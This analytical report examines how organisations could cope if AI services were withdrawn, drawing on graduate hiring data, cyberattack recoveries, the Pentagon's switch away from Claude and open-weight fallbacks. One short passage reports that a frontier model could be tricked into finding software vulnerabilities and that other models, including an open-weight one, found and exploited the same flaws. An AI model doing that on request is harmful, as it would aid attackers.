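In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a large government survey and found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. The rate was 7.3%, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for the summers since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). The rate also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised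 the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both findings could be true. If a graduate can't get a job handling claims and works in a café instead, the unemployment rate does not rise, but there is one fewer claims handler. The number of young people in each occupation is therefore more useful than the number out of work for judging who could take over from an AI. Fairlie and Wu also warn that graduates in 2027 and later could fare worse if workplaces keep increasing their use of AI.

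### Is remote work the real cause?

Remote work may explain some or all of the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn partly by overhearing colleagues and asking quick questions, and managers may find it harder to supervise someone working from home. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler put the correlation between the two rankings of occupations at 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

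Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

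*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), an analysis published by the New York Fed, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The timing also supports this explanation, since Infobae reports that Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the fall in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT's release.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for the remote-work measure Lambert and Schindler use made little difference. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms going back to 2018. Young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group, and 15 points less after the adjustment. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cut the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates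 together left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance.

The education result is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' job prospects, or AI may have hurt them because graduates do the kind of work it can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the two groups of occupations were diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The two research teams also measured different outcomes, one the number of young employees and the other the junior share of new hires. On this evidence, AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

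People who were never hired miss the same training whether the cause was remote work or AI, so the cause makes little difference to an employer's future supply of experienced staff. But if the cause is remote work, hiring could recover, because Lambert and Schindler expect managers to get better at teaching juniors remotely. If the cause is AI, the supply of trained people would shrink in the same occupations that are coming to depend on AI, and probably faster as AI improves.

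### How much would thinner hiring lengthen the lag?

A 19% gap among people aged 22 to 25 would have a small effect at first. Suppose people work in an occupation from 22 to 61, with equal numbers at every age. Those aged 22 to 25 are then a tenth of the workforce, and the gap removes about 2% of it. If every later intake were also 19% smaller, and nobody joined mid-career to fill the gap, the workforce would be about 5% smaller after ten years and 10% smaller after twenty. Most organisations could cope with that in an emergency by paying for overtime.

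The calculation assumes that employers keep everybody else, which they may not. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. These are expectations, not hiring decisions, and large firms are overrepresented in the sample. But if the managers are right, the number of trained people could fall much faster than the gap among young workers implies.

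It also assumes that the young people who are hired learn to do the work unaided. Rost and Stephany asked a random half of their sample to imagine needing extra capacity for routine entry-level tasks, and the other half to imagine needing it for complex ones. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the tasks were complex. If firms hire accordingly, beginners will spend more time on work that requires judgement, which would prepare them well for a cut-off. But they may never do the routine checks that their predecessors started with, and after a cut-off somebody would have to do thousands of those by hand.

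Employment figures can't show which of these is happening. Payroll records don't distinguish an experienced handler who could settle a claim alone from a newcomer who has only ever approved an AI's summaries. They also leave out former employees who could return, so they may understate fallback capacity in an occupation that has only recently cut jobs. And a national average can hide local shortages, as when air traffic control was only 4% short of staff overall but had much larger shortages at some of its busiest facilities.

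## Could organisations go back to manual processes?

An organisation can sometimes return to manual work within hours, but it needs suitable equipment or records as well as skilled people. After three large cyberattacks, staff kept electricity supplies, aluminium production and hospital care going without most of their computers. They coped best where they still had manual switches or paper records. In all three cases the computers eventually came back, but an organisation whose supplier has cut it off may never get its AI back.

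### What people need to do the work by hand

If 100 experienced claims handlers reported to the insurer on the first morning without AI, they would know how to judge a claim but couldn't settle one yet.

Organisations need current written procedures to go back to manual processes. The insurer's old manual describes policies it no longer sells, because for five years staff have updated the AI agents' instructions instead. Those instructions may help, since people write them in ordinary language. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research company IDC says that a company can keep its own copies of prompts (the instructions it gives a model) and of the model's outputs. But the prompts don't explain tasks the model can already do without instructions, such as reading a vet's invoice.

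The handlers also need records that a person can read. Customers used to fill in a form with a box for each fact, but now they may describe the accident to a voice agent, which leaves the facts in a ten-minute recording. If 1,000 unsettled claims were stored this way, listening to them would take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

People who take over work from an AI service also need somewhere to enter their decisions. An insurer may have stopped paying for its old claims software, or the software may no longer connect to the bank. Factory workers need buttons or levers to control a machine, and a newer model may not have them.

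Organisations can easily overlook whether staff still have the legal authority to do the work. Each handler once had permission to approve payments up to a limit. If the insurer has since restricted that permission to the automated system and two managers, the 100 handlers can only recommend payments. Changing the rule might take an afternoon, but someone senior has to notice the problem and sign the change.

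Even with all of this, 100 handlers may be too few, because the number of claims may have grown since people last handled them.

### Ukraine's power companies in 2015

At about 3.30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, staff at three Ukrainian electricity companies saw cursors moving across their screens by themselves. Intruders had taken control and were opening circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the attackers also tried to slow the repairs by changing passwords, wiping computers, disabling devices that link substation equipment to the network, and swamping one company's phone lines.

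Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that power was back everywhere within three to six hours. One company lost 30 substations at about 3.30 p.m. By 6.56 p.m. it had reconnected all 80,000 customers it reported at the time as affected.

The control systems took far longer to recover. All three companies were still operating under constraints when US investigators published their account two months later. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

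The companies restored power quickly because their breakers still had a manual mode and they still had crews who knew how to use it. SANS warns that utilities relying more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

Restoring power in Ukraine also suited manual work unusually well. Once a crew has closed a breaker, electricity flows to thousands of homes without a separate decision for each one, whereas an insurer has to decide every claim individually. The recovery is therefore good evidence for keeping manual controls on equipment, but a poor guide to how quickly an office could recover.

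### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, suffered a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so the attacker can demand money for the key. The attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs before a worker in Hungary took the whole company offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its network using backups.

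Most of Hydro's factories could keep running at first, because their machines did not depend directly on the office network. But workers at many of them no longer knew what to make. Hydro shapes aluminium by pushing it through tools called dies. It has more than 50,000 of them, and workers relied on software to find the right one for each order. At a plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, staff rang customers to ask them to resend their orders. They printed the orders from old PCs they found in storage, and salespeople carried the paper to the machines.

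The ransomware attack on Hydro hardly affected its plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium. The plant's sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all orders every Monday morning, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Elsewhere in the company, people searched waste-paper baskets for customer data. The Belgian plant was also lucky that the attack came on a Tuesday, when the printouts were one day old, because some of them would have been out of date by Friday.

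Former Norsk Hydro employees returned to help after the ransomware attack, though accounts differ about what they did. BloombergQuint describes pensioners printing and sorting orders at a plant in Magnor, Norway. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, says that retired volunteers knew the old paper system. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, told the Norwegian regulator that they also knew how to control machines by hand, which nobody in the current workforce had ever done. He did not go as far as headlines that said pensioners had saved the company. Retired operators can only help with machines that still have manual controls, and Molland said that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" from its machines and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

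The worst-hit division, Extruded Solutions, recovered most of its output in under three weeks. Hydro put the division's production at about 50% of normal capacity on 21 March. It was at 70–80% by 26 March (Hydro, 2019), and Hydro told investors that three of the division's units were averaging around 90% by 5 April. The other divisions produced close to normal throughout, but Hydro says this took a lot of manual work.

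If minimum service meant 70% of normal output, the division's substitution lag was about a week. The offices took longer. Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) reports that billing and invoicing were still running late on 5 April. Three weeks after the attack, Hydro had four working PCs in the United States. Molland said most of the group went without its computers for six to eight weeks, and the company had still not fully recovered in September.

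The losses also continued after production had largely returned. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) estimates the cost at 400–450 million Norwegian kroner for the first quarter, which ended 12 days after the attack. The company eventually documented losses of more than 800 million kroner, so roughly half came after that quarter. A calculation that stopped at the end of the substitution lag would have left out most of that later cost.

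### Ireland's health service in 2021

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, ransomware began encrypting files at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and many went back to pen and paper. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

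The HSE refused to pay, but the attackers published a working decryption key six days later anyway. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, gives these dates for the recovery:

| Date | Days after the attack | State of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | All HSE systems off |
| 21 May | 7 | Investigators confirm that the key works |
| 14 June | 31 | About 47% of servers decrypted and 51% of applications restored |
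| 21 September | 130 | All servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications restored |

The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the HSE's 130 days with an average of 70 for restoring service after an attack. Without the decryption key, restoring service would probably have taken much longer. The HSE would probably also have lost a significant amount of data for good, since PwC found that it copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time.

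These dates are for computers, so they overstate how long patients went without care. Many patients could still see a doctor, who could write notes by hand. Radiotherapy is harder to provide with paper records because it depends on machines and detailed plans for each patient. A health service can therefore have a lag of a few hours for one kind of care and several weeks for another.

PwC concluded that the units still using paper patient records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. It also took their reliance on paper as evidence that the HSE needed to modernise. Both conclusions are reasonable, but modernising those units would remove the fallback that had just worked, unless the HSE deliberately kept paper records in use.

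Two of the delays were unrelated to clinical skill. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most urgent ones. Doctors, nurses and midwives also had to wait until a week after the attack for clinical indemnity, which covers them if a patient claims for harm. Before then, some may have hesitated to treat people without the usual records.

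Manual work also created more work later. In December, PwC advised the HSE to keep reconciling the medical data that staff had recorded through temporary processes. Until that is done, a doctor who looks up a patient on the computer may miss a test result from the summer. An early newspaper figure put the total cost of the attack at €100 million, as the HSE replaced 30,000 devices and tried to catch up with thousands of cancelled appointments (The Irish Sun, 2021).

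### What if the old system never comes back?

The Irish and Norwegian cases are especially useful because each allows a comparison between parts of one organisation hit by the same attack. The Belgian plant had the same owner and IT platform as the plants that struggled, but it had its orders on paper. The Irish hospital units with paper records belonged to the same health service as those without. Plants and hospital units differ in other ways too, so the comparisons don't prove that paper made the difference, but it is the most likely explanation.

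None of these organisations had to work by hand forever, and some of their methods would have failed if they had. Hydro paid its staff in Brazil by copying the previous month's payroll and removing people who had left, which its chief information officer thought was about 90% accurate. That was sensible for one payday, but after a year the payroll would be too inaccurate to use because nobody would have recorded pay rises, new employees or changes in hours. Similarly, staff can put off sending invoices and reconciling medical notes for weeks if they expect the system to return and help them catch up.

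Staff will also put up with more if they can see an end to it. Hydro's information chief said its employees worked overtime and weekends without complaint, and that a company without that willingness might not survive. An emergency that lasts for years is harder to staff, as the aftermath of the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike showed.

Withholding could last indefinitely. Hydro had backups of its data, and the HSE received a key to decrypt its files, but a company that rents an AI model has no copy of it to restore. Yu told ITPro that saved prompts and outputs do not let a company generate anything new while the service is unavailable. The insurer would therefore have to build a manual process that it could run for years while sending invoices on time and keeping staff to normal hours.

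In other ways, losing an AI service would be much easier to handle than these attacks. The insurer's email, phones, printers and customer database would still work, and nobody would need to check every PC for malicious software. Its staff could start on the claims the first morning, whereas the HSE's teams needed ten days just to produce a safe procedure for restoring systems.

But the attacks mostly took away information and left people's judgement intact. An Irish doctor without a computer could still diagnose a patient. If AI agents had been making the insurer's decisions, it would still have all its files but too few people who knew what to do with them. Ordinary ransomware recoveries therefore probably make returning to manual work look easier than it would be for an organisation that had delegated its decisions to AI.

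### Has the work outgrown the people?

A manual process that once worked may no longer be large enough. Suppose that before the insurer had AI agents, it received 500 claims a day, and 100 handlers settled five each. Claiming then became so easy that customers started to claim for losses they would once have ignored, and now 1,000 claims arrive each day. As in the earlier example, minimum service means settling 600 of them, which is 100 more than the handlers used to settle in a day.

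If the insurer got all 100 handlers back, at full skill and with everything they needed, they would settle 500 claims a day and still fall short. It would need 120 handlers, more than it has ever employed. In general, if handlers work at their old speed:

workforce needed ÷ old workforce = g × m

Here g is today's workload divided by the workload when people last did the work, and m is the share of today's workload that counts as minimum service. For the insurer, g is 2 and m is 0.6, so it needs 1.2 times its old workforce. With a fivefold increase in workload, the old workforce would be enough only if four-fifths of the work could wait.

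Growth of this kind can mean that an organisation has to train new staff as well as bring back former ones. The insurer would need 120 handlers, but only 100 former handlers could return after a six-week refresher. The other 20 would be newcomers, who need a nine-month course. Unless the former handlers all worked a fifth longer, doubling the number of claims would have lengthened the lag from six weeks to nine months without anybody losing any skill.

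Work can grow in variety as well as volume. People shaped aluminium long before they had computers, but BloombergQuint notes that computers have made the work much more complex. A worker with a paper catalogue could probably find the right die among 500. Finding it among 50,000 would be much harder, and perhaps nobody at Hydro has ever done it from memory.

A good reply is that much of the extra work could stop in an emergency. Suppose 300 of the original 500 claims were urgent, and all the new ones are for cracked phone screens and spoiled food. Minimum service might then still be 300 claims a day, which 60 handlers could manage, and the insurer's remaining staff can already settle 250.

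Organisations cut their workload when they have to. The US government restricted flights after the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, Irish hospitals cancelled operations, and Hydro supplied some customers from stock. If many AI providers withheld service at once, part of the workload might also disappear by itself. Customers who use an AI assistant to file insurance claims would have to write their own, and some wouldn't bother. That would not happen if only the insurer lost its AI, because its customers' assistants would keep sending claims.

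The argument that organisations could go back to manual processes is weaker when other people have come to depend on the extra volume AI provides. If a hospital uses AI to read twice as many scans, surgeons, clinics and patients will start to plan for twice as many results. After a few years, going back to the old number would leave people waiting for treatment they had been told to expect. The minimum service an organisation must provide depends on what others rely on, so it can rise while the AI is running.

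Cutting back on new work helps less when past work still needs maintenance. A software team might make 100 changes a month to its program without AI and 300 with it. If it loses the AI, it can stop adding features immediately. But after three years with AI, it will have made 10,800 changes instead of 3,600, and it still has to fix faults and security holes in all of them. It could switch off some features or go back to an older version, but only if no customer relied on what it removed.

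### How many fallbacks would work?

Companies often name human oversight as their answer to an AI failure. Shelby accepts it as a safeguard only if the human route is staffed, those people can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to keep the route usable. A fallback that exists on paper but has no resources does not count, and he wants firms that discover one to treat it as seriously as any other major weakness in their resilience.

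Hydro's experience shows why the test is useful and where it is too strict. The company had detailed plans for a cyberattack and had practised them, though for a smaller incident. At some of its plants, manual operation would have failed the test because nobody on the staff had run the machines by hand, yet it worked, partly because retired workers volunteered. A company would be unwise to count on such volunteers, especially if it had dismissed them to save money. The Belgian sales manager's printed orders were much simpler than Hydro's emergency plans, but he renewed them every week, and they worked.

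Shelby does not specify how many staff are enough to pass the test or how often they should practise, and he describes his classification as qualitative. He suggests that later work could score how much time and effort a replacement would take. The insurer could make the test more exact by asking whether its staff can correctly settle 600 claims a day for as long as the AI might be unavailable. The only convincing way to find out is to run a drill with the AI switched off.

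Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations could go back to manual processes. Shelby works through three invented examples. He suspects that many firms leave AI out of their resilience planning because one department typically looks after AI, another looks after continuity, and the two rarely share a register. This is a plausible reason for concern, but he doesn't measure how many firms leave AI out.

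Yu thinks that organisations intending to depend deeply on AI currently have few ways to keep a service running without it. He also thinks that AI still usually speeds up an application rather than forming its core. If he is right about both, most companies could cope without AI for now because they have little to replace, not because they have prepared. Their position would get worse as AI took over more of the work, even if their fallbacks stayed the same.

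ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions in early September 2026. These lasted only two to three hours, which is too short to reveal which companies had a working manual process.

Financial regulators may have better evidence. Since 2025, British financial firms have had to be able to show that they can stay within their impact tolerances, and Shelby argues that this requirement already covers AI. Regulators could therefore ask each firm when its staff last ran the service without AI and how much of the normal workload they managed.

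Until somebody collects such answers, we can't assume that important organisations have working fallbacks just because they have the most to lose. The HSE was legally an operator of critical infrastructure, and it had rated a cyberattack as likely (75%) in its own risk register. According to The Stack, the HSE still had almost no documented plans for recovering its IT systems from a large ransomware attack.

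## Could users switch to another AI provider or run a model themselves?

An organisation that loses one AI provider can switch to another within hours if it has already signed a contract with the new provider, tested its model and approved it for use. Without that preparation, a switch can take months. In 2026 the US Defense Department took just over seven months to replace Anthropic's models, even though it could keep using them in the meantime. If several providers stop at once, the best alternative to manual work is an open-weight model, if the organisation can find machines to run it on.

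### The steps of a switch

When the invented insurer loses its provider, it can open an account with a competitor in minutes and get a key, the code that lets its software use the new model, but the remaining steps take longer. The insurer would be sending customers' bank details and medical histories to a company it has never dealt with, so its lawyers have to settle where that company keeps the data and what it may do with them. A security team has to approve the connection. Engineers have to reconnect the tools the agents use, such as the policy database search, and rewrite the prompts, because instructions tuned for one model often work less well with another. After testing, the staff still have to learn where the new model tends to make mistakes.

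These are rough estimates for a firm like the insurer, not measurements:

| Step | Prepared in advance | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | minutes | hours to days |
| Contract | already signed | days to months |
| Prompts and tools | hours | days to weeks |
| Testing | hours | weeks |
| Security approval | already granted | weeks to months |
| Staff habits | days | weeks |

In the earlier example, the insurer needed four weeks to move its fraud check to another provider. Suppose the contract takes the first week. The prompts then take one week and the testing two, while a security review runs alongside them for all three weeks. If the review took six months instead, the fraud check would be out for about 27 weeks, and hiring more engineers would not shorten the outage.

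Shelby recommends building an abstraction layer, software between a firm's applications and the model that lets the firm change providers without rewriting each application. He also advises against relying on features that only one provider offers. Both measures save engineering time, but they don't speed up contracting or the security review.

A small test may not show an insurer that a replacement model is worse than the old one. If the old model got 2% of claims wrong and the new one gets 4% wrong, a trial on 100 past claims would find about two errors by the old model and four by the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 claims, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and the insurer could be fairly confident that the new model is worse.

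But somebody has to know the right answer to all 1,000 claims. The old model's decisions are a poor answer key, because a new model that corrected the old one's mistakes would appear to be making errors. The insurer needs people like Anna, who checked claims for fraud by hand for ten years. If she has left and only Chloe remains, the insurer can't tell whether the replacement works. Human fallback capacity therefore affects the speed of the AI routes as well as the human one. The simple formula for the lag leaves this out because it treats each route separately.

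### The Pentagon's seven months without a cut-off

The US government had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude.

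A memo on 6 March gave commanders and contractors 180 days. It allowed exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and the department's chief information officer had to approve each one personally.

The Defense Department had a contract with OpenAI by the second week of March, so contracting did not hold up the switch. On 17 March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,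 2026). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

Officials disagree about whether the military has stopped using Claude in Maven, the intelligence platform run by Palantir, which was the hardest part to switch. Analysts there used Claude to sort satellite and drone data, identify possible targets and write one-page briefs. Michael said in September that Maven had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the department was still using it in operations against Iran in the week before the announcement. Michael was defending his department's decision, and several of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may not have known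 about every change. If Michael was right, moving Maven took perhaps four or five months.

Neither figure measures a substitution lag, because the department never lost the service. It could keep using Claude until each replacement was ready, so it had less reason to hurry than after a sudden cut-off. In an emergency, it might have waived some approvals and accepted a worse model. But its chief AI officer expected to need more than a month before beginning, even during a war. For the first few weeks, the quickest fallback would probably have been analysts working as they had before 2024.

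The case also shows that access to a good model may restore only part of the work. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The department's unclassified AI platform had models from other companies, but the official could not use it to build agents or connect it to an email inbox. This is one person's impression, and it concerns a different platform from Maven. But an insurer could have the same trouble if it replaced agents connected to its claims database with a chatbot for staff.

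Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Some contractors had avoided that. Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lockheed made that prediction before it had switched, so the prediction is weaker evidence than a record of how the switch went. Capital Brief reported that defence start-ups were replacing Claude within days of the order, but a start-up using Claude to write code needs far fewer approvals than a military command with classified networks.

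The courts have not fully settled the dispute. A California court struck down one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other in September. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models therefore still face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). President Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but in October the company agreed a 40% discount for government bodies. By its own unverified count, use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year (both figures are from Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). An organisation may therefore spend months leaving a provider that others in the same government never had to leave.

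### Two easier switches

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, described in the first section, was much more sudden. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company applied the government's order to everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and customers were without the model for about 18 days.

Most users could fall back on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. This is about the easiest switch possible, because a customer that stays with the same provider keeps its contract, its account and probably its security approval. Finding every program that needed to change was the hard part. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules, since some systems adopt a provider's newest model automatically. A firm could therefore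 have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it.

The restored service was also slightly different because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocked the technique the government was worried about, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer who had waited for Fable 5 to return would have had to test it again.

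Cursor, the programming tool that is due to lose access to OpenAI's models, had much more notice. On 28 August, OpenAI told Cursor's owner, SpaceX, and proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes this as the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, so a customer's access can depend on a clause it had no reason to think about when it signed.

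Cursor already offered models from several companies, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could still reach OpenAI's models in other ways, such as through their own OpenAI account or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. These are other routes to the same service, like the VPNs that Italians used during the ChatGPT ban.

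OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any new models during the notice period. Withholding new models causes no outage, so Cursor would still work on 11 November as it had in August, but anyone who wanted OpenAI's latest model would already have had a reason to leave.

### Could the other providers take everyone?

A provider's market share is a poor guide to how badly its departure would hurt a particular customer. OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies but served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, while Anthropic supplied every commercial model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Shelby reports that a parliamentary committee heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a few providers, but he doesn't give market shares or say how many firms use more than one.

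He does show how a firm can underestimate its dependence. In his third invented example, one provider supplies a customer-service assistant, some internal tools and a system that analyses documents from new clients. The firm might judge none of these critical, but it would lose them all at once, and the same few engineers would probably have to switch them all.

Market shares matter more for working out whether the remaining providers could cope. If a provider with a share s of all AI work withdraws, and the others were using a fraction u of their capacity, then the others can handle this much of the total:

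work still done = (1 − s) / u, up to a maximum of 1

If a provider with 40% of the market withdraws while its competitors are running at 80% of capacity, the competitors can do at most 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, of the original work. They lack the capacity for the remaining 25%, which is more than 60% of what the missing provider used to do. If they had been running at 60% of capacity, they would have had just enough room to take on all of it.

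A firm that has contracts with two providers may be well protected if it alone loses access to one, but much less so if thousands of others lose access at the same time and turn to the same backup. The backup provider would have to choose whom to serve, and would presumably favour customers who had paid to reserve capacity. Customers with only an account and an API key might get error messages for weeks.

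### The outage of 3 September 2026

Something like this may have happened briefly on 3 September 2026, when services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed on the same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times in US Pacific time. Anthropic reported errors in three of its leading models at 6.23 a.m., and xAI reported problems with its Grok models. OpenAI told *Wired* that a "routing error" had begun at about 7.43 a.m. OpenAI marked its problem as fixed at 9.15, Anthropic at 9.16 and xAI at 10.05.

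SpaceX, which owns xAI, confirmed that a failure at its data centre in Memphis had disrupted Grok, and apologised to "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines. Anthropic was very likely one of them, because it had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, but neither company appears to have confirmed this. Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, none of which reported an outage in its cloud that day.

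OpenAI's failure is harder to explain. The company attributed it to a routing error, but some users on the social network X suggested that people had overloaded ChatGPT by rushing to it when Claude and Grok failed. The timing fits, because OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Anthropic's and ended within a minute of it. However, the end times are when the companies marked their problems as solved, which may not be when users stopped having trouble. Extra traffic can expose a routing error, but so can a routine software change, and nobody has published evidence of a surge.

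Whatever the cause, all three services had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. A company's plan to switch from Claude to ChatGPT would have worked for the first part of the morning but not the rest. A longer failure of the same data centre would have been a better test, since Anthropic might have moved its work to other clouds within days.

### Clouds, chips and one country's law

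Anthropic and xAI compete for customers, but both appear to have been relying on SpaceX's machines on 3 September. A cloud owner that withheld its machines could interrupt several AI companies' services at once, even if none of those companies chose to stop.

A halt in chip sales would affect users more slowly. Most advanced AI chips come from a few designers and manufacturers, but data centres could keep using the chips they already have. An embargo would mainly stop providers from expanding and from replacing broken machines. It would do the most harm if it coincided with another withdrawal, because the remaining providers couldn't expand to meet the extra demand.

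OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all American, so switching among them offers little protection against a US government order that covers all four. The Fable 5 directive was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review, and it also covered foreigners living in the United States. The controls can reach models inside other vendors' software, so a foreign insurer could lose its AI agents under the directive even if it had never opened an account with an AI company.

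A broader order would do far more harm to the interests of the government giving it. Even the narrow June directive lasted less than three weeks. Cutting off every foreign customer from every American model would cost the companies much of their income and give competitors abroad a large new market. This makes a broader order less likely, but if one were given, an insurer would still struggle to switch in the first month, because foreign providers would have a queue of new customers and the insurer would be starting its contract and security review from nothing.

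### Open-weight models

An open-weight model limits how long such a cut-off can last, because its developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. The insurer could run one on its own or rented machines, or buy access from a company that runs one for many customers.

The fallback model only needs to be good enough for minimum service, even if it is worse than the best closed model. A good guide to that standard is the model the insurer used when it first gave the task to AI. The Australian food-spoilage system from the first section has been working since July 2025, so an open model from late 2026 that is as good as the closed models of mid-2025 could probably do the same job. The fallback is less certain for tasks that organisations have handed over since then, especially those that only the newest closed models can do.

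Anthropic's tests during the Fable 5 dispute provide a little direct evidence on whether other models could do the same work. The government was worried that Fable 5 could be tricked into finding certain software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same ones, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi also showed how an attacker could exploit one of them. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no unusual danger, and the vulnerabilities were simple. The tests don't show whether other models could handle long or difficult jobs, but much office work is neither long nor difficult.

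### Finding the machines and the people

Suppose each insurance claim takes 200,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) across all three agents. A thousand claims a day then take 200 million tokens, or about 2,300 a second around the clock. If one server with eight AI chips can process 3,000 tokens a second, the insurer needs one server, plus a spare in case it breaks. It could afford both before a cut-off, but if it ordered them afterwards, it might wait months for delivery because others would be ordering the same machines.

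The company behind a large programming tool might need thousands of servers, too many to keep idle as a backup, so it would have to rent them. Whether it could would depend on what was being withheld. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, the machines it rents would still exist, and their owners could rent them to companies running open models. Total computing capacity would hardly fall, though moving the work would take time. If the cloud companies were also withholding service, or a government had forbidden them to serve certain customers, those machines would be unavailable. Google both develops models and owns a cloud, so it could withhold both at once.

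| What is cut off | Switching provider | Open model on rented machines | Open model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | works | works | works |
| All AI companies in one country | foreign providers only | works if clouds may still serve the customer | works |
| That country's clouds as well | foreign providers only | foreign clouds only | works |
| New chips only | works, but providers cannot grow | works, but clouds cannot grow | works until machines fail |

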